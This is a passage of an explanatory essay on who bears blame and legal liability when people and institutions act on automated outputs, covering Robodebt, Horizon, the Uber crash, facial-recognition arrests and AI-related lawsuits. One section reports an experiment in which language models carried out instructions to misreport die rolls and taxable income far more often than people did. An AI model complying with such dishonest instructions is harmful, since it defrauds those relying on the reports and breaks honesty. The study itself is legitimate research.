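| Second Sight, objector | Post Office ended its contract | None | Lost the work in 2015 | No |
| Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, Robodebt | Serious corrupt conduct | Not referred to prosecutors | None reported as a result | Yes, apart from the finding |
| Kathryn Campbell, Robodebt | 12 conduct breaches, no penalty | None | Resigned from a later post in 2023 | No |
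| Renée Leon, Robodebt | 13 conduct breaches, no penalty | None | None reported as a result | Yes, apart from the finding |
| Scott Morrison, Robodebt | Cleared of corrupt conduct | None | Not over Robodebt | Yes |
| Mark Rutte, Dutch benefits | None | None | Resigned in 2021, then formed a new cabinet | No |
| Dutch tax authority | Fines of €6.45 million | Prosecutors declined in 2021 | Not applicable | No |
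| Paula Vennells, Horizon | Lost her CBE in 2024 | No charge by November 2026 | Had left in 2019 | No |

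## Who deserves blame when a person follows a machine

Few of the people behind Robodebt, the Dutch fraud controls and Horizon have faced a penalty, but that doesn't show that they deserved none. Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral blame, known as the control condition and the epistemic condition (Kiener, 2025). A person must have had some control over whether the harm happened, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, that her conduct could cause it. When an employee follows an automated output, she and the people above her often meet both conditions only in part, so each has a plausible excuse.

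### The clerk, the manager and the executive

Suppose that Ms Hughes handles 400 claims a month, and her agency's adherence target lets her depart from the score in no more than 2% of them, or eight. Her manager chose the 2% limit, and an executive bought the software two years ago. Mr Dolan's score of 41 comes up after she has used her eight overrides, so she accepts the refusal.

Ms Hughes controls this one decision but not the target. The manager has never seen the file but controls how many mistakes get through. If 10% of scores lead to the wrong result, 40 of the 400 claimants are affected, and a clerk who spots every error can correct only eight without missing her target. The executive controlled whether anyone tested the form before the agency paid for it.

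Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have found out. Ms Hughes has a good excuse if she had three minutes for the file and never reached the physiotherapist's letter, because her manager set that pace. The manager may not know that 10% of scores are wrong, but if she collects monthly figures on overrides and none on successful appeals, her ignorance results from what she chose to count. The executive has a good excuse if he asked for test results and the vendor gave him false ones, but a poor one if he never asked. Executives who don't want to hear legal advice, like those at Human Services during Robodebt, can't fairly use its absence as an excuse.

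How far pressure excuses a person depends on what they could lose and how serious the harm is. It excuses Ms Hughes more if she would lose her job than if she would lose a small bonus. Even the threat of losing her job doesn't fully excuse her, because Mr Dolan stands to lose the money he lives on and she had safer ways to help him, such as ringing him about the appeal deadline. The manager and the executive may have savings targets to meet, but they can usually push back at less risk, and a demand for savings doesn't oblige anyone to cap overrides at 2%.

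An employee has some reason besides fear to follow an instruction she doubts, because her agency may know things she doesn't and claimants benefit when every office applies the same rules. That reason is strong when she has only a hunch, but weak when she has a fact the software never received, such as the physiotherapist's letter. If the executive ordered the manager to set a target, she can plead obedience for setting one, but not for choosing 2%. The executive can plead obedience only if a minister told him to buy the system.

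On these facts, the manager has the weakest excuses. She could have stopped counting justified overrides against her staff, and would have lost little by doing so. Ms Hughes deserves some blame if she read the letter and did nothing. That doesn't reduce the manager's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

### Dennis Thompson and the problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the difficulty of finding one guilty person in a large organisation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

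1. An official is to blame for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, and did so without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.
2. Many officials contribute to a government decision, in different ways.
3. Each of them can point to someone else's contribution, or say that she lacked knowledge or choice.
4. It is therefore hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible.

Thompson, like Bovens, would go on to judge each official separately and consider their excuses. He thinks blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts what responsibility means.

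One common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same thing. If Ms Hughes had refused to process Mr Dolan's file, a colleague might have sent the same letter. But all 30 caseworkers in her office could say this, so accepting the excuse would clear all of them, even though together they sent every letter. The excuse has more force when resistance is useless. Officials whose supervisors may well overrule them, like the US immigration officers who favoured release, have less control over the result, but they still choose what they put their names to.

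Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" can cover: a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for Mr Dolan's refusal is fragmented. The designer is responsible for the box that takes one number, the manager for the limit on overrides, and Ms Hughes for ignoring the letter. Each could apologise for their own part, and Mr Dolan might still find nobody who would apologise for the refusal as a whole.

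### Andreas Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), blamed the kind of machine rather than the size of the organisation. His argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, not just on rules that someone wrote.
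3. Its maker and operator therefore cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. So neither deserves blame for the harm it causes.

Since the machine cannot properly be blamed either, nobody can. Matthias concluded that society must stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, because anyone could work out in advance what averaging would do to a person with irregular earnings. For learned systems, its weak point is the inference that nobody is to blame for behaviour nobody could predict. Suppose a model scores 10,000 claims and gets 10% wrong. Nobody can predict which 1,000 people will suffer, but an executive who has tested the model on old claims can expect about 1,000 errors, so he deserves blame if he doesn't pay for a proper check of each refusal. The argument is stronger when a system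 keeps learning after the test or is used on people unlike those in the test, because the error rate may no longer be 10%, though even then the executive could have repeated the test.

### Madeleine Clare Elish and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is mainly about who gets blamed, not whether anyone deserves it. Elish notes that control over a complex system is spread among its designers, managers, software and operators. After an accident, however, journalists and investigators look for a human close to the event and blame the operator, who had little control over how the system behaved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

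One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that years of reliance on the autopilot had helped make those mistakes likely, but the crew received much of the attention.

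Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident, since people can blame an operator who doesn't deserve it. But an operator who had real control and ignored what she knew isn't what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", even if others deserve more blame.

### The reply that people chose the machine

Several philosophers deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) considers weapons that choose their own targets. The case for a gap depends on the premise that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm, which he rejects. A commander may not know which house the weapon will hit, but she can decide not to send it into the village. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues more generally that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. It includes more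 than blame, since people can also demand that those who use a machine explain themselves and change how they use it.

The reply, in its simplest form, is that whoever chose to deploy the system answers for what it does. This applies well to managers who carried on after warnings, as they did with Robodebt and Horizon. It also fits Kiener's argument that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage.

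But someone who chooses to use a system is responsible for the risk he took, though not to blame for every bad result. Suppose the executive had tested the form on people with fluctuating conditions, let clerks override freely and paid for quick appeals. A few claimants would still lose money through error. He had control and knew mistakes would happen, but the risk might still have been reasonable. In that case nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody does when a careful surgeon loses a patient, although Mr Dolan would still be owed his money.

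The reply also barely addresses explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps, including separate gaps in blame and public accountability. If Mr Dolan's score of 41 came from a learned model, he could identify the executive who bought the model, but that executive might not be able to explain the score to him.

### The prosecution after the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as a safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her defence said she was only listening to it.

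The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The software detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. An Uber rule meant to prevent needless braking then delayed the response by one second, so the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set the carmaker's emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier.

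No driver can react in 0.2 seconds, so Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by watching the road throughout. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Managers had video of them but rarely checked it.

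The technology news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving group, had also warned executives by email days before the crash. He wrote that the test cars were often in collisions and that some drivers did not seem properly trained.

In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

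Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's theory. She had real control and failed at the main task Uber gave her. But Uber designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours beside software that usually needed no help, and it did little to check that she was watching. The NTSB's findings give good grounds to blame both, but only she has a criminal record for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) notes that Arizonans also attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with Herzberg's death.

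### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Facial-recognition software uses machine learning to turn a face into a numerical code, then looks for similar codes in a database of photographs. It usually returns a list of possible matches, which officers are supposed to treat as leads.

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a Shinola shop 15 months earlier. He was innocent, but they held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit alleges that Detective Donald Bussa took a match from facial recognition software and put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six. The witness who picked Williams was a security consultant who had seen the theft only on the same dim surveillance footage that the police had. According to the complaint, Bussa did not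 tell the magistrate who issued the arrest warrant that she had never seen the thief in person.

A line-up like this adds much less evidence than it seems to, because the software finds people who look like the thief. Suppose, with invented figures, that a match has a 20% chance of being the right person, and that a witness picks the right person 70% of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the thief than the other five people in the line-up, she would pick him about one time in six, and her choice would raise the chance that he was guilty to 51%. If he were a lookalike whom she would pick half the time, her choice would raise it only to 26%. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said that the technology used alone would misidentify someone 96% of the time, which would put the chance of a correct match well below the 20% assumed here.

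Bussa had some grounds to plead ignorance. The complaint itself alleges that he had no training as a detective and that the department had no policy on facial recognition. In *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024), the police said that officers were working under general policies on technology at the time. Yet Detroit's manual made each officer responsible for knowing its directives. In *The Deposition of Christopher G. Graveline* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023), Graveline, who runs the department's professional standards bureau, estimated their length at 350 to 500 pages. But Bussa didn't need a policy to see that a person who has only watched a video is not an eyewitness.

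The city took two positions on Bussa. According to the complaint, Craig called the work "clearly sloppy, sloppy" at a public hearing. Graveline, whose deposition answers bound the city, accepted that the software had misidentified Williams but said that Bussa's method complied with the Constitution. He denied that the warrant request lacked sufficient evidence.

Michigan Public (2020) asked the mayor, Mike Duggan, whether the officers should have been fired or disciplined, and he answered that officials would look at that. The department does seem to have acted against several people, including Levan Adams, the detective who requested the facial-recognition search. The exhibits to Graveline's deposition include an official reprimand for Adams, the decision on his appeal, and notices of discipline for Lieutenant Kozloff and Rodney Cox. They list no such notice for Bussa, although that doesn't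 prove that he escaped discipline.

Williams settled with the city in June 2024. The settlement restricts how police use facial recognition, requires training and lets a federal court enforce the terms for four years, Michigan Public reported. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) ended the case against Bussa as well as the city, so no jury decided whether he had violated Williams's rights.

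In a later Detroit case, police chief James White said "the detective should have done a better job", according to BridgeDetroit. Internal affairs opened an investigation into the officer, LaShauntia Oliver.

Two lawsuits active in 2026 show officers and agencies taking very different approaches to blame. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. They relied on a facial-recognition match and an employee who picked him from a line-up, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Dillon has sued three agencies and two individual officers (*Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, ACLU), and his claims are still allegations. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which supplied the comparison, responded that a match alone can never justify an arrest.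 It said an agreement required the Jacksonville Beach police to send officers for training, Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports. The response may state the law correctly, but it also protects the technology by blaming the person who used it, as Elish would expect.

Officer Jager of Reno, Nevada, arrested a man named Killinger after a false facial recognition match. In a January 2026 deposition, Jager "took full responsibility" and testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to Killinger's amended complaint, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger's lawyer put more weight on the city's failure to train its officers. An officer who takes full responsibility can help the employer, because an American city is liable in such cases only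 if its own policies, customs or training contributed to the violation. The officer also rarely pays much. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases against the police.

### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not the officers

Criminal law explains much of the difference. Arizona, like most states, makes it a crime to cause a death through gross carelessness, but there is no equivalent crime of carelessly arresting an innocent man. To convict an officer of violating someone's civil rights under federal law, prosecutors must prove that he did so wilfully, which is very hard when he can say he believed the match.

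Police officers also share the decision with more people. In Williams's case, another detective requested the search, a consultant picked the photograph and a magistrate signed the warrant. When Williams's lawyers asked whether police had arrested him on insufficient evidence, Graveline replied that they had acted on a "lawfully-obtained warrant". By contrast, nobody had approved what Vasquez did in the seconds before the crash.

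An officer can weaken this protection by hiding the software from the people whose approval he needs. The warrant affidavits in a Louisiana case cited "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The judge who approved them therefore could not have weighed the risk of a false match. The case still ended in a $200,000 settlement rather than a prosecution.

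The kind of mistake probably matters too. Bussa is accused of trusting an output too much, which looks like doing his job badly. Vasquez was supposed to distrust the software but wasn't watching it, and a camera recorded her looking down. Mock jurors also tended to judge doctors more leniently for agreeing with an AI system than for rejecting its advice. But Herzberg died, while Williams went home after 30 hours, and that alone might explain the difference. These few cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

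### Are people punished less for delegating to a machine?

Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Participants had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether to use their own answers or delegate, knowing that one randomly selected answer would determine whether another participant got extra money. Half could delegate to a human participant and half to an algorithm, which the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4 for each possible combination of choice and result.

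These are the average adjustments when the answer was wrong:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Could delegate to a person | Could delegate to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| The delegate | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

Participants gave a small reward on average even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Delegating to the algorithm increased the reward by a statistically significant 44 cents, while delegating to a person barely changed it. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help decision-makers avoid punishment.

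The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Showing that an algorithm protects people better than a human delegate requires the 44 cents to be reliably larger than the 10 cents for delegating to a person. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values puts the standard error of the difference at about 27 cents, so a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in five. Participants didn't seem to expect any protection either. Of those who could use the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could use a person, and that difference could also be due to chance.

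A later experiment found no such protection for people who took advice rather than delegating. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible after following AI advice than after following human advice, but punished them no differently.

### Do people behave less honestly when they delegate?

The evidence on honesty is stronger. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments. In one, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned between one and six cents for each, according to the number reported. They could therefore cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program in one of three ways, and the share who were honest depended heavily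 on which:

- 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves
- about 75% of those who wrote a rule for each number
- about 50% of those who chose example data to train the program
- about 15% of those who turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if the roll is 2, report 6".

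The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14% would have looked honest. But most people who wrote rules made the effort to enter six honest ones, so carelessness probably explains only part of the drop.

An adherence target resembles the dial. An executive at a company like naviHealth can ask for stays within 1% of the forecast without telling a case manager to send home a patient who can't climb the stairs. The experiment tested instructions to software, not to staff, so it doesn't show that executives set targets for this reason. It does suggest that they may use a target to ask for things they would not put in writing.

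Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and AI language models responded to instructions to cheat. In the die-roll game and a second game about declaring taxable income, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most.

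An agency that replaces caseworkers with software may therefore lose people who would have refused an improper instruction. The experiments probably overstate how many would refuse at work, since the human agents risked only a small bonus, while Ms Hughes would risk her job.

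## What courts have made institutions and vendors answer for

If Mr Dolan wins his appeal, the agency will pay the benefit it should have paid. To recover anything for the months in between, such as interest on money he borrowed, he would have to sue the agency, the vendor or an individual official. A judge would ask whether that defendant broke a legal duty to him and caused a loss that the law compensates, which is a narrower question than who deserves moral blame. People in Canada and the United States have sued all three after automated systems harmed them, and so far they have done best against the organisation that used the system.

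### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to the page it linked to, claims could not be made after travel. Moffatt flew both ways at full price and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada refused.

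Moffatt sued the airline for negligent misrepresentation, without a lawyer, in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

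Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

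He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. (His own itemised figures support C$20 more, because he twice made a C$10 mistake in adding up.)

Moffatt had unusually good evidence. A screenshot showed what the chatbot said, and an Air Canada employee admitted in an email that its words were "misleading". The airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on, or any evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether it used machine learning, but he could decide the case without knowing.

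The decision does not bind the courts, and the same claim would not help Mr Dolan. He never relied on the score of 41, because he never believed it and the agency never showed it to him.

### What remains of the nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage member from Wisconsin, entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict, the statistical tool behind naviHealth's staff targets, to cut off care the patients still needed. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the insurer did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but denies nearly everything else of substance, including any liability.

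In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims. Federal Medicare law overrides many state laws that patients might otherwise use against a private Medicare plan. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the remaining claims are that the companies broke the terms of the Evidence of Coverage, the document describing members' coverage, and failed to honour it in good faith.

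*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore have to show that the software made them, whether or not its forecasts were accurate. This theory would give a patient little help if a doctor read the file carefully but ended payment too early. If a doctor approved a reasonable forecast date without opening the file, the insurer might have broken its promise, but the patient would struggle to show a loss. An insurer could also weaken future claims of this kind by promising less in its plan documents.

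The work of naviHealth's physician reviewers is therefore central to the case, and most of the evidence about it is in the company's files. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of the tool, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The families' lawyers objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it had not understood their theory of damages well enough to raise the defence sooner. After a 41-minute hearing on 1 September, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins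 allowed the change and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

That ruling, the latest found, decided only that UnitedHealth may argue the defence. Almost three years after the families sued, no court had certified the case as a class action or decided whether the software or the doctors ended anyone's care.

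### Workday and the vendor's liability

Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within minutes or in the middle of the night. Some of Workday's tools score how well an application fits a job. Mobley's lawyers allege that these tools learned from past hiring and put older, Black and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

Workday wasn't offering the jobs, so Mobley needed a reason to hold it responsible for who got them. He first argued that it was an employment agency. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected this because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday might be its customers' agent, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing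 others.

Workday replies that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. This could well be true of an employer whose recruiters read every application, but it would be less convincing if they read only the 20 ranked highest out of 500. The plaintiffs need to know how customers actually used the scores, which Workday's contracts with those customers won't establish.

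Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let those based on disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. On 6 March 2026, she held that job applicants can bring such claims over age. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Lin also dismissed claims under California's anti-discrimination law from applicants living outside the state, because they had not connected those claims to California. She dismissed the claims of a woman with cancer and asthma because the woman had not explained how the software could have detected either illness.

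The plaintiffs rewrote both sets of claims, and on 22 June Lin let them proceed. She held that California law could protect applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The disability claim now rests on the theory that software can detect indirect signs of illness, such as a pattern of absences that fits medical treatment.

Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a company acting for an employer is liable for its own part in discrimination. An applicant who proved such a claim could recover from the vendor without first winning against each of the 100 employers that turned him down. But Lin was assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations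 were true. She also struck out a new race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.

Proving disparate impact requires data on many applicants. Suppose software advances 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. The difference of ten percentage points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mobley can't make this comparison from his own rejections, however many he has, because he doesn't know who else applied.

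On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler made that comparison harder to obtain by ruling that attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the data from Workday's tests of its tools for bias. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Workday did not lose this protection by stating publicly that it tests for bias.

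Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to work this out, and ordered Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so those reports could show what it knew about disparities.

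The ruling on bias tests can reasonably be defended, because a company that had to give unfavourable results to its opponents might not test at all, and then nobody would fix the software. But the ruling also lets a company advertise that it tests its product while keeping the results from the people the product rejected. A client alert on Mondaq, written by lawyers who represent employers, recommends that lawyers direct such audits from the start so that the audits don't create a record the other side can obtain.

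After Lin's June ruling, Workday asked her to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants. It also asked her to undo her 2025 provisional approval of a group age-discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that the plaintiffs haven't shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, so no common evidence could settle everyone's claim. It adds that most customers have never used one of the three disputed features, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Nobody has yet proved in court that the tools discriminate, and Lin plans to hear arguments in March 2027.

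### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied fixed rules and compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped checking once her benefits ended. If she didn't reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software could issue a fraud finding without an employee opening her file.

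The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000. It collected these debts by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

After complaints and a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93%. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. These rates are shares of the people accused, not of everyone who claimed. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much employees helped, because they may have handled different kinds of case.

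Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in a state court in 2015. Michigan's public bodies are generally immune from ordinary negligence claims, so the claimants argued that the agency had violated the state constitution by taking their property without due process. The state objected that they had filed too late and that the constitution gave them no right to damages.

In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from when the agency took someone's property, not from when it first accused them. In July 2022, it ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for this kind of violation. Three months later, the state agreed to settle for $20 million, on top of the money it had already refunded. Split equally among the 40,000 people wrongly accused, that would have been about $500 each, but those who had lost nothing to the agency had no claim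 in the lawsuit, which was about seized property.

In *Cahoo v. SAS*, Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants instead sued individual agency officials and contractors that had worked on the system, including the software company SAS, in federal court. They sued under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while exercising a state's authority.

The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects a public official from paying damages unless she violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official in her position would have known about it. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to dismiss the due process claim on this ground, because it had long been clear that a state must give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. But the court assumed that the allegations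 were true, as Lin later did in Mobley's case.

In 2023, the Sixth Circuit upheld judgment for the officials and contractors still in the case. The officials kept their immunity because the claimants' evidence did not show that what each official personally did broke clearly established law. The claims against the contractors failed because the claimants could not prove that the companies' own work had caused the violations.

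Lawsuits over automated decisions can run into the problem of many hands, in which several parties contribute to one harm. A false accusation might depend on a bad comparison of records, a notice sent to an unused account and a decision to use software to determine fraud. If one company wrote the comparison, another managed the project and officials approved the notices, each can say that its part would have done no harm without the others. A contractor can add that it built what the agency ordered. In *Bauserman*, the claimants didn't have to separate these contributions, because all of them led to one agency taking their money.

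Without qualified immunity, a clerk like Ms Hughes might face a personal lawsuit for accepting a score that her manager had told her to accept. But it also protected the more senior people in Michigan, who had more influence over how the system worked.

### The layoffs at Meta

In May 2026, Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that it was laying them off. On 13 July, 26 of them sued under pseudonyms. They allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that the systems marked down anyone who had been on medical or family leave or who had a disability.

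The employees say Meta used a language-model assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked employees' messages and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing. They also allege that Meta counted how much each person used AI tools. They do not claim that anyone gave the software medical records. But an engineer on leave for three months types nothing and uses no AI tools, so a score based on activity would rank her low even without information about why she was away.

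Meta denies this, saying that its decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" and that it did not use employees' AI usage to identify whom to lay off. Both accounts could be partly true if managers made the final choices after looking at scores, but the employees had no evidence that this happened.

The plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick to stop the layoffs while they pursued their claims. On 17 July, he refused an emergency order because they had not shown that they would suffer harm that money could not repair later. He said their case was hard to prove because "They were not in the rooms where it happened." Since they could not rebut Meta's account, he said he was bound to accept it, Inside Retail reported.

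Four of the employees were on work visas and might have to leave the country if they did not find a new sponsor within about 60 days, a risk the judge considered more than speculation. He did not block their layoffs either, but he ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had chosen them, according to IBTimes UK's *Four Visa Workers Say Meta's AI Chose Them for Layoffs*. He did not order an explanation for the other 22 employees.

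All 26 workers had agreed to take workplace disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They could go to court only because their agreements made an exception for temporary court orders. CNA's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers who filed AI* notes that employers more often use such exceptions to protect trade secrets.

Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper, and for a simple dispute about unpaid wages it may be. It suits this kind of claim less well because each employee must bring her own case and the evidence stays confidential. If one of the 26 obtained the scoring formula in her arbitration, the other 25 might each have to seek it again. Workday's applicants avoided this problem because they had never signed anything with Workday.

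Orrick held a further hearing on 24 August on a longer-lasting order, which would have kept the employees in their jobs until arbitrators decided their cases. He said they were unlikely to get it. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reported that the evidence had not persuaded him they would probably win. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where he said they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

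### What an insider could add

An audit might show that employees who took leave lost their jobs more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of Meta's employees had taken protected leave and that it laid off 150 of them. At the company-wide rate of 10%, it would have laid off about 100. The excess of 50 is more than five times the standard deviation of about 9.5, so it almost certainly did not happen by chance. The 26 laid-off employees can't calculate this themselves, because only Meta knows how many people who took leave kept their jobs.

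Even that result would not show that AI was responsible, because managers who resent absences could produce the same excess without any software. A manager who helped draw up the list could say whether it began as a software ranking, which measures went into the ranking, and how many names people changed. If she testified that her team received a ranked list and returned it unchanged the next day, Meta would find it much harder to argue that people had made the decisions.

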